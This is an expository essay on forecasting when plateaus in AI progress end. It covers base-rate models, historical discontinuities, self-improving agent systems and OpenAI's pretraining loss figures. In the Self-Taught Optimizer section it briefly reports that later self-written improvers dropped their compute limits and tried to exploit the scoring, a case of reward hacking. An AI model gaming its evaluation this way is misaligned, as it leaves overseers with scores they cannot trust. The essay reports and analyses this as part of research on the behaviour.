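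Davidson's central estimate for N was 300, which after 64 failures gives a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of AGI in the next 16 years. The failures reduce the chance for the next year only from 1/300 to 1/364, so he concluded that the lack of AGI so far was not strong evidence that it would take much longer. Anyone whose estimate was far below 5% must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

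To choose N, Davidson looked at groups of comparable cases. One group was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and his eleven examples had a median completion time of 75 years. In a toy example with invented numbers, scientists solve a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years. For the formula to give 25% after 20 trials, N must be 61. He called his evidence for N weak and thought anything between 100 and 1,000 was reasonable. With N in that range, the 4% estimate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

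An observer of a learner can use the same reasoning. With v = 1, N − 1 is the median number of trials that the observer expected at the start of the plateau. If M is that median wait, T the length of the plateau so far and t the period ahead, the chance is

t / (M + T + t).

The learner had run for 2.75 million steps before the maze plateau. If an observer had guessed then that the next record would take about as long again, by the end of the plateau they would estimate an 11% chance (1/9.03) of a record in the next million steps. An observer who had initially expected to wait 50 million steps would estimate 1.8%. The initial guess would matter less after a much longer plateau.

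### What counts as a trial

The choice of trial strongly affects the estimate even when the observer picks N sensibly. Davidson repeated his calculation using a fixed percentage increase in the total work of AI researchers as the trial, and again using a percentage increase in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Easy problem | Central case | Hard problem | Easy problem, counting from 2000 |
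|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 9% | 4% | 1% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 15% | 8% | 2% | 25% |
| Computing power | 22% | 15% | 2% | 28% |

When trials are calendar years, N is 100 for the easy problem, 300 in the central case and 1,000 for the hard problem. The last column keeps the easy problem but counts failures only from 2000. The estimates are higher when trials measure researchers' work or computing power. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 contain far more trials than the same number of past years. Davidson combined the three definitions, allowed for a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

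The same problem arises with a single learner. Suppose its record has not improved for ten weeks and its operators give it a computer ten times as fast. With a uniform prior, counting weeks gives a chance of about 9% that the plateau ends in the next week. Counting computing steps gives 50%, because the learner will do as much search in the next week as in the last ten. Steps are the better unit if the amount of search limits the learner's progress, and weeks are better if it is waiting for data or people.

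Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI and how quickly they were improving. In 2021 he thought that this made his near-term estimates too high, but the omitted evidence now points much more toward early AGI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that AGI may come within reach in the next decade or sooner. A commenter on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a guide to Davidson's method, objected that research has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability. The objection is weaker for a learner, whose plateau begins at a recorded time step, but an observer still has to guess M.

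Davidson acknowledged that his assumption that every trial has the same chance is also unrealistic. If a discovery requires several stages in sequence, the chance of completing it is low at first, then rises. Suppose a learner needs a preparatory change and then a final one, each taking five million steps on average. One million steps into the plateau, the chance that it ends in the next million is about 4.5%. After 5.28 million steps it is about 10%, because the learner has probably made the preparatory change by then. A longer wait therefore makes success more likely, the reverse of what happens with a uniform prior. Davidson tested models with several stages and found that after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two. This is because an observer who does not know how many stages remain cannot rule out that only one does.

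### How often technologies have jumped

An observer can also estimate the chance by counting how often sudden gains have occurred elsewhere, without considering how the system works. The largest such count is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by the research group AI Impacts, which last updated it substantially in 2020. It covers 38 trends in areas such as bridge spans, explosives, ship sizes and chess programs.

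The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a figure had been rising by two units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years' progress in five years, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that 12 of 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump, and that ten events caused all of these jumps. The events included the first transatlantic telegraph in 1858, the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. On average, a trend had 0.001 such jumps a year. About 1.4% of new data points were large, robust jumps, and the share was 4.9% in trends that had at least one. The ratings of the best chess programs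 had no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

At 0.001 a year, the chance of a large, robust jump in the next ten years is about 1%. This is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers chose trends that they suspected contained jumps. Their 16 metrics that measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Someone who tracks one narrow score should therefore expect more surprises than someone who tracks overall usefulness.

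In fourteen of the fifteen trends that had a sharp change in their rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace concluded that further rapid progress may be much more likely after a jump, but she described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

As in the maze, a discovery that raised the record only modestly opened the way to larger gains in superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found that a ceramic, an unexpected type of superconductor, worked at around that temperature, which was close to the earlier trend. A related ceramic reached more than 90 kelvin the following year, and by 1988 the record was about 125.

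The height of the tallest buildings plateaued both before and after a burst of growth. Over seven thousand years, the tallest structures grew from five metres to thirteen. Egyptian builders then set five records in about a century and reached 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

These examples also show why the counts are hard to use for plateaus. The size of a jump depends on the earlier rate of progress, so when a trend is almost flat, a small gain can count as centuries of progress. On a complete plateau, the earlier rate is zero and the measure is undefined. An observer would instead have to compare the gain with the rate over a longer period that includes earlier records.

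### The case for smooth progress

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind offered an explanation for these counts as part of their case for planning on roughly continuous progress in AI. They argued that when many people work hard to improve something, the work divides into many streams, each with its own smaller problem. How a breakthrough in one stream affects the whole depends on how the streams fit together.

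If every stream is necessary, the others still limit overall progress after a breakthrough in one. If the streams can replace one another, overall progress is the sum of their contributions, and sudden gains in some coincide with slow periods in others. With 100 equal and independent streams, doubling one stream's contribution raises the total by only 1%, and the total's relative random variation is a tenth of a single stream's. Researchers also tend to solve the easiest problems first, so a single idea with a huge effect becomes harder to find as a field matures.

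The DeepMind researchers claimed that progress is continuous relative to inputs such as computing power and research effort, but they made no such claim about calendar time. If AI systems take over AI research, effort may grow so quickly that progress looks like a jump in calendar time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power, adjusted for more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it takes a little over a year to run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost. The number of human researchers had to grow by roughly the same factor to keep computer chips improving at the same pace since the 1970s.

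The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar view from the study of innovation, where most of the value usually comes from many small advances. He proposed a test of whether AI is an exception. Papers in most disciplines follow the same distribution of citations once each count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI research consisted of unusually large breakthroughs, its citations should be more concentrated in a few papers than those of other fields. Hanson expected to find no such difference, but he conceded that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case the distribution would look the same however large the breakthroughs were. A reader of his essay raised the harder objection that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, but none produced an explosion until all were in place.

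### The case for jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who debated Hanson for years, does not dispute that most innovation is gradual, but he argues that a mind that improves minds differs from other technologies. In 2008 he described several ways in which gains could compound. One discovery can lead to another in a cascade, or feed back into its own cause in a cycle. A single insight can make a whole class of problems easier. An AI can also use its intelligence to redesign that intelligence, which he called recursion. He added unknown unknowns as a fifth source of surprise.

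In 2013 he expressed the idea in economic terms as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", the extent to which better thinking produces still better thinkers. Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software and the amount of hardware stays fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware does twice as much research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, growth accelerates, and if it produces less than a doubling, growth slows. The DeepMind researchers reviewed estimates of how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. For computer chess the estimate was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other kinds of software the median was above 1, but the data were too limited to establish that the true value is above 1. The evidence is compatible with both acceleration and slowdown.

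Yudkowsky also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Without using human knowledge of the game, it soon played better than programs that had started with that knowledge. He thought this showed that capability can leap ahead even without self-improvement. Hanson replied that one large advance should hardly change estimates of how often large advances occur, just as one large earthquake should hardly change estimates of how often large earthquakes occur, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

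The dispute is partly about what counts as a jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that Yudkowsky's 2008 arguments can also support progress that is very fast but continuous. The DeepMind researchers similarly accepted that cycles and recursion could cause drastic acceleration over time, but denied that these would cause jumps relative to inputs.

They allowed one exception. A large enough paradigm shift, meaning a replacement of the current basic approach to AI, could create an entirely new set of problems with a different rate of progress, and the record of established fields might then be no guide. Genewein and colleagues call it "near impossible" to predict true paradigm shifts or their effects, but they expect such shifts to come in response to reaching the limits of the current approach. If they are right, a plateau may make a paradigm shift, the event that the historical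 record is least able to predict, more likely by giving researchers a reason to look for a different approach.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* rates the default chance of a large jump as quite low and finds the arguments that AGI is different uncompelling, "but not decisively so". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts, leaves the question more open. It says that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau (perhaps for lack of data or energy), continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. It gives no probabilities for these outcomes.

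### When the estimates disagree

An estimate from inside a system sometimes disagrees with a historical base rate only because the two measure different things. The waiting-time formulas give the chance of any new record, however small, while AI Impacts counted only very large gains. The two can then be multiplied. If an observer estimates a 16% chance of a new record in some period and treats that record as a typical data point from AI Impacts' trends, the chance of a large, robust jump in that period is 16% × 1.4%, or about 0.2%. With the 4.9% rate for trends that have jumped before, it is about 0.8%.

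Estimates can also seem to conflict because they use different units. AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 a year comes from periods when people did the research. If automation fit ten years' worth of research into one year, the same rate per unit of research would imply a 1% chance in that year.

Bridges and explosives may also be the wrong comparison cases. The argument about many streams applies to a large field, where thousands of people work on separate problems. Schmidhuber's learner had a single search, so nothing averaged out its lucky finds. For a system like that, earlier plateaus of similar learners are better evidence. The hardest case is a single self-improving system that does a large share of a field's research, because it resembles both a single learner and a large field.

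The estimates may still conflict after these corrections. The observer can then give each estimate a weight and adjust the weights by how well each estimate has predicted the plateau so far. Davidson weighted his definitions of a trial this way. Suppose an observer gives equal weight to two models of a field that has gone ten years without a large jump. One is based on the details of current research and has a median wait of five years. The other uses AI Impacts' rate of 0.001 a year.

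| | Research-based model | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of ten years without a jump | 33% | 99% |
| Weight after ten years | 25% | 75% |
| Chance of a jump next year | 6.3% | 0.1% |

The combined chance for the next year is 25% × 6.3% + 75% × 0.1%, or about 1.6%. Ten years without a speed-up have halved the weight of the research-based model, but it still accounts for almost all of the combined figure. When one model gives a chance close to zero, the combined chance depends mainly on the weight given to the other. Hanson and Yudkowsky could therefore agree on every historical figure and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten, because they weight the models differently.

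The weight an inside estimate deserves depends on the evidence for it. If an observer can calculate that a Levin search will reach a known solution's conceptual jump size in its next round, the history of other technologies is irrelevant. A researcher's feeling that a breakthrough is close is much weaker evidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

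## How the scores of self-improving language-model systems move

Schmidhuber's and Solomonoff's learners found their improvements by blind search. Newer self-improving systems use a language model to propose each change. On a small scale, researchers let a program use a model to rewrite its own code, and keep the new versions that do well on a test. On a large scale, AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. The small systems mostly run too briefly to show a long plateau. The clearest large-scale case is OpenAI, whose results were nearly flat from 2023 to 2025 and then improved steeply in 2026.

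### Fewer trials, each more expensive

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, contrast their system with older theory, which often assumed a search that ignores the goal and picks programs at random or lists them in order. A language model can instead read a description of the goal and propose changes that suit it.

Suppose a program would work better if it kept its three best attempts instead of only the best one. The change takes perhaps 200 characters of code. A blind search over 95 printable characters would need about 1,300 bits to find that exact text. A language model was trained on thousands of programs that keep a shortlist, and may well write another when asked for an improvement. If one in eight of its proposals works, it needs three bits to find the change.

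The model is still very unlikely to produce any particular 200 characters. But only the total probability of all the programs that would work matters, and an observer can estimate it by requesting many proposals and counting the successes. Testing the proposals is slower than requesting them. If each test of a coding agent takes three hours, a three-bit step takes about a day.

In most of the small systems, the language model never changes. Once the program has tried the ideas that the model readily proposes, the remaining improvements may be very hard to find. Scores should therefore rise quickly at first and then plateau, the reverse of what Schmidhuber saw. A better model would be the most likely way to end the plateau.

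### A program that improves its own improver

The Self-Taught Optimizer starts with a short program called the seed improver. It sends the language model GPT-4 a piece of code and a description of how that code will be scored, asks for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then give the improver its own code to improve. An improver's score is the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of test tasks. The new improver works on its own code in the next round, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

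GPT-4 proposed several known search methods, including genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local maximum. It also proposed some techniques that other researchers published only after its training data ended.

The main task was to work out which bits of a string determine its label when some of the labels are wrong. The average score on new examples over five runs rose during the first three rounds. Scores in individual runs sometimes fell, partly because GPT-4's answers vary and partly because an improver that is better at the task isn't necessarily better at improving itself.

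Zelikman and colleagues then tried one of the better improvers, which had gone through four rounds, on five tasks it had not worked on before.

| Task | Seed improver | Improver after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between string grids | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two | 58.7% | 74.2% |
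| Finding the relevant bits, no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The same change in the improver raised the score by 54 points on the logical formulas task but by only 1.5 on the facilities task, so whether an observer saw a large jump in performance would have depended on which task they tracked.

Four rounds are too few for a plateau like the one in Schmidhuber's maze. The improver that GPT-4 wrote would also have cut such a plateau short, because it stops the search after three rounds without progress. In the maze, the same rule would have ended the run long before the burst.

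The loop's results also depended on the strength of the model. With GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, two weaker models, repeated self-improvement lowered the scores. Anyone who tested the loop only with those models could easily have concluded that it didn't work.

Some score gains in such a system may not be real. Zelikman and colleagues first put the limits on computing time in the seed improver's instructions to GPT-4, but later versions of the improver dropped the limits and tried to exploit the scoring. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the score, which the improver does not rewrite.

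### Why the best agent may be the wrong one to build on

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a larger system of this kind, which it presents as a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, with tests in place of proofs. The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round it selects parents from an archive of agents, and each parent modifies its own code to produce a child. The system tests the child on programming tasks and either adds it to the archive or discards it. On SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

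An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a programming task. But the agents cannot change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, much as Schmidhuber's 1994 learner could not change the routine that judged its modifications.

The Darwin Gödel Machine may keep adding promising agents to its archive during a long plateau in its best score, because it can go back to a weaker agent and develop it in another direction. The Self-Improving Coding Agent always lets its best agent so far make the next change, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, so a plateau may mean that it is stuck at a local maximum.

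Researchers at KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025). They found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will become. Their system therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks, and its ten descendants average 47, with a best score of 51. Agent B solves only 44, but its ten descendants average 52, with a best score of 60. A system that ranks agents by their own scores would keep modifying A. One that ranks them by the scores of their clade (the agent and its descendants) would choose B. Agent A may score higher because it uses tricks that suit the test but don't help it edit code, while B may have better editing tools that raise scores only after several changes.

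The researchers call the clade's value "clade-level metaproductivity". They prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this quantity could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate it from the descendants produced so far, and a new agent has no descendants. Schmidhuber's rollback rule has a similar weakness. It credits a modification with the rewards that follow it, so it cannot judge the modification until some time has passed. During a plateau, the top score is therefore of little use for predicting which agent will produce the next record, or whether any agent will.

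Later systems leave less of the procedure fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Because the agent changes as it works, a score from the start of a long task may no longer apply by the end.

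### When a new model replaces the old one

Changing the underlying model can change the kind of improvements a system makes. In one public contest, the goal is to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly marginal improvements to an existing solution. Most of their gains came from shortening the training schedule, which every run by either model cut from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. The newer Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

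A similar contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a target score on eight chips. Developers later used one contribution to the contest, the training method Muon, to train large models such as Kimi K2. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, counted four recent contributions by AI agents as of April 2026.

The evidence that these systems produce original ideas is mixed, however. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave several 2026 models a training contest without internet access. The models differed greatly, including in how they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

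### OpenAI's plateau and its end

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, with figures for a measure of progress that the company had tracked for years. The paper concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI calculates it on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of the training data.

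Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on a capability index that combines many tests. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures. The table combines the two sets, with p as a geometric mean.

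| Model | Year | Loss | Typical p | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% | – |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 0.91 | 40% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 2026 | 0.76 | 47% | – |

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model from February 2025, set a modest record low in between. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, leaving out the company's internal model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year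 after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Nine months at the new rate lowered the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The plateau was only in pretraining, however. OpenAI's models improved greatly during those years through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers, and by reasoning at length before answering. As the table shows, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, according to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Whether progress seemed to stall or speed up in 2024 therefore depended on the measure. Even among capability measures, one of the four in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration.

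Pachocki also describes a burst in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and solutions then arrived one after another. This may be partly because small gains per token multiply over a long answer. Lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the exact text of a typical 100-token passage about three million (e¹⁵) times as likely, a gain of 22 bits. A moderate fall in loss could therefore turn an impractical search into an easy one. Other parts of training also improved, so this can't be the whole explanation, and Mowshowitz doubts that the data show how much the lower loss contributed.

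### Burst, feedback or stored-up progress?

OpenAI's loss curve shows a plateau followed by a burst. Schmidhuber explains such bursts as one discovery making the next ones easier to find, but there is little evidence of that here. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and only a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models.

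gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gives a more detailed version. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. It then solved its problems with pretraining and used the accumulated improvements and chips within a few months. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the explanation that others have to beat.

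If gw is right, improvements kept arriving at an ordinary pace during the plateau, and only their use was delayed. The burst should then fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Under Schmidhuber's explanation, improvements should instead keep getting easier to find. Nine months of data are too few to decide between the two explanations.

Some of the curve's shape may come from how the loss was measured, as the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has little held-out data. The tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, also changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produces 5% fewer tokens for the same text, a model that predicts the whole text equally well has about a 5% higher loss per token. That could hide an improvement made in 2024, which would flatten the earlier line and exaggerate the sevenfold ratio, but it could not by itself cause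 a sharp fall two years later. Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819 on the same data with the same tokenizer, so OpenAI is not the only company to reach losses well below GPT-4's.

Feedback would produce a differently shaped curve. In Solomonoff's 1985 model, the rate of progress is proportional to c, the size of the community of human and artificial scientists, so progress is seven times as fast when artificial scientists contribute six times as much as human ones. Suppose that computing power per dollar starts out doubling every two years and that R, the rate of spending on artificial scientists, is half of Solomonoff's constant A. The rate of progress then doubles in about 2.9 years and reaches seven times its original value 2.1 years after that. It reaches the infinity point ten months later.

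An acceleration like that would have been visible long before it reached a factor of seven, but OpenAI's loss barely moved in 2024 and 2025. The model can produce a sharper bend if progress is faster at the start. With the tenfold annual growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the rate goes from twice to seven times its original value in under four months, then becomes infinite about six weeks later. That version doesn't fit either, because OpenAI's loss has fallen for nine months at a rate that METR could describe with a straight line.

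### What a forecast made in 2025 would have said

At the end of 2025, the best loss was GPT-4.5's 0.876, and it had been falling by about 0.022 a year. An OpenAI employee who extended that trend would have forecast a loss of about 0.86 for November 2026 and 0.76 for early 2031. OpenAI had reached 0.76 by November 2026.

The waiting-time formula with a uniform prior would have predicted the timing better. GPT-4.5's record had stood for ten months, so the formula gave an even chance of a new record within the next ten months. It could not have predicted how far the loss would fall.

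Outsiders had no loss figures and relied on news about individual models. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that the three leading companies had stopped releasing much larger models, and cited reports that recent large training runs had disappointed all three. GPT-4.5 then seemed to confirm that progress from pretraining had ended, and GPT-5 used less computing power for pretraining than GPT-4.5.

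In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* argued that the scaling of pretraining had paused temporarily because companies lacked enough chips for the next scale-up and reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve models. It estimated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations to continue the earlier trend, which would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to resume the trend, and GPT-6 Astra's training run did use nearly 10²⁷ operations. Looking at the plateau's causes therefore gave a much better forecast than its length alone allowed.

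### How strong the feedback is

The best evidence for feedback comes from Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. It found that more computing power did not explain the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so outsiders cannot check it.

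The released models alone are also consistent with a single step up at the Mythos models followed by progress at the old rate, as Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Three stronger internal models make that explanation hard to defend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a step combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

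nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, observes that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold speed-up in 2024, when coding agents were still too weak to explain it. Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the cause at Anthropic may be that it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. This matters for forecasts, because a change of training method raises the rate of progress once, while feedback should keep raising it.

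Whether feedback can sustain itself depends on how quickly research gets harder. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion*", estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to keep itself going. In a simple version of such a loop, a strength of 1 means that each gain causes another of the same size. At a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, a 10% gain leads to a further gain of 1 to 2%, then to smaller ones, for a total of 11 to 12.5%, so progress speeds up somewhat and then settles. Solomonoff's equations always reach an infinity point because they contain no such fading. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be underestimating it too.

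Whether progress is smooth or sudden also depends on the kind of improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains were mostly independent, so they should produce fairly smooth progress, and automated researchers could test many of them one at a time. But Patel and Han think the main value of the design changes was to make much larger training runs possible. A company sees little of that benefit until it has the chips for such a run, and then the benefit may arrive all at once.

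### Can the models make the discoveries themselves?

Pachocki thinks that what has happened in mathematics may happen next in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He considers a rapid series of advances in pretraining conceivable as soon as 2027. This would require models to find new training methods as well as help people build them.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a test of how well agents do research without a clear target. Two agents spent up to six days on the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors rejected what both agents wrote. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and finished with more than half of their budget unspent.

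These failures matter especially for plateaus. Schmidhuber's learner reached its bursts because it had no way to stop early, so it kept searching through millions of steps without a new record. The agents stopped early, as did the improver that gave up after three rounds. A system with good first guesses but little persistence will find the easy improvements quickly and may never reach a discovery that takes a long search. But persistence is easier to add than knowledge, because an operator can run many agents for longer, or forbid them to stop early, without waiting for a better model.

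## Signs of a coming jump inside the system

A system's score can jump while the system improves at an ordinary pace, or stay flat while the system changes a great deal inside. In both cases, the jump seems sudden only to someone tracking the score instead of a better measure of the system's progress. Some learning systems have such a measure, but others don't.

### Jumps that come from the score

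Suppose a task has 20 steps, any mistake spoils the result, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right out of 20, on average | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 17% | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 33% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 59% | 12% |
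| 0.97 | 19.4 | 86% | 54% |

Between the second row and the last, the system gets about a fifth more steps right but completes 47 times as many 20-step tasks. Small tests exaggerate the effect. With only 20 test tasks, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time has about a four in five chance of failing all of them, which makes it seem unable to do the task.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this explained most of the reported "emergent abilities" of language models. These were abilities that small models lacked and that appeared sharply in larger ones, at sizes nobody had predicted. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model ranks the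 right option first.

Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same outputs. Models in the GPT-3 family seemed to improve suddenly at adding four-digit numbers when only exact answers counted, but they improved smoothly with size when scored by how many corrections each answer needed. When tested on many more questions, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance.

Later work found jumps that this argument does not explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two multiple-choice exams over the course of pretraining, using accuracy and two continuous measures based on the probabilities the models gave to the options. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*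 (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time.

The statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps can miss them. It divides a model family's total gain by the typical gain from one size to the next. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total gain is 85 points and the typical gain is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although the last model scored 70 points higher than the one before it.

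Another possibility is that the jump is real but its timing is partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of copies of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Copies of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their data. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that could not, with few in between. The most common result jumped at a certain network size, but the share of successful copies mostly rose gradually as the networks grew.

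The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous error measure. They also randomised the last layer of a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in 80 different ways, trained each copy further, and found the same pattern. When 5% of the new training data came from a multiple-choice exam, most copies scored near zero on that exam. At 10% the copies split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 scored at about chance level or higher.

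One change in the addition experiment was abrupt. No network succeeded below a minimum size, but some copies succeeded as soon as the networks had three layers or two attention heads (components that select which earlier parts of the input to use) per layer. Above that minimum, the share of copies that succeed is the useful measure, because someone who trains only one model of each size will see a jump wherever a copy that happened to fail is followed by a larger one that happened to succeed.

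*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which of the others reflect a real change of mechanism. Anyone who relied on the system failing at 20-step tasks faces the same consequences whether or not the mechanism changed. But an observer who had tracked accuracy per step could have predicted the jump, as long as mistakes were independent and the system could not correct them.

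### Progress the score does not register

In other cases the system reorganises itself while its score stays flat. The best-studied example is grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to handle them.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums wrap round to 0 at 113, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but almost none of the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

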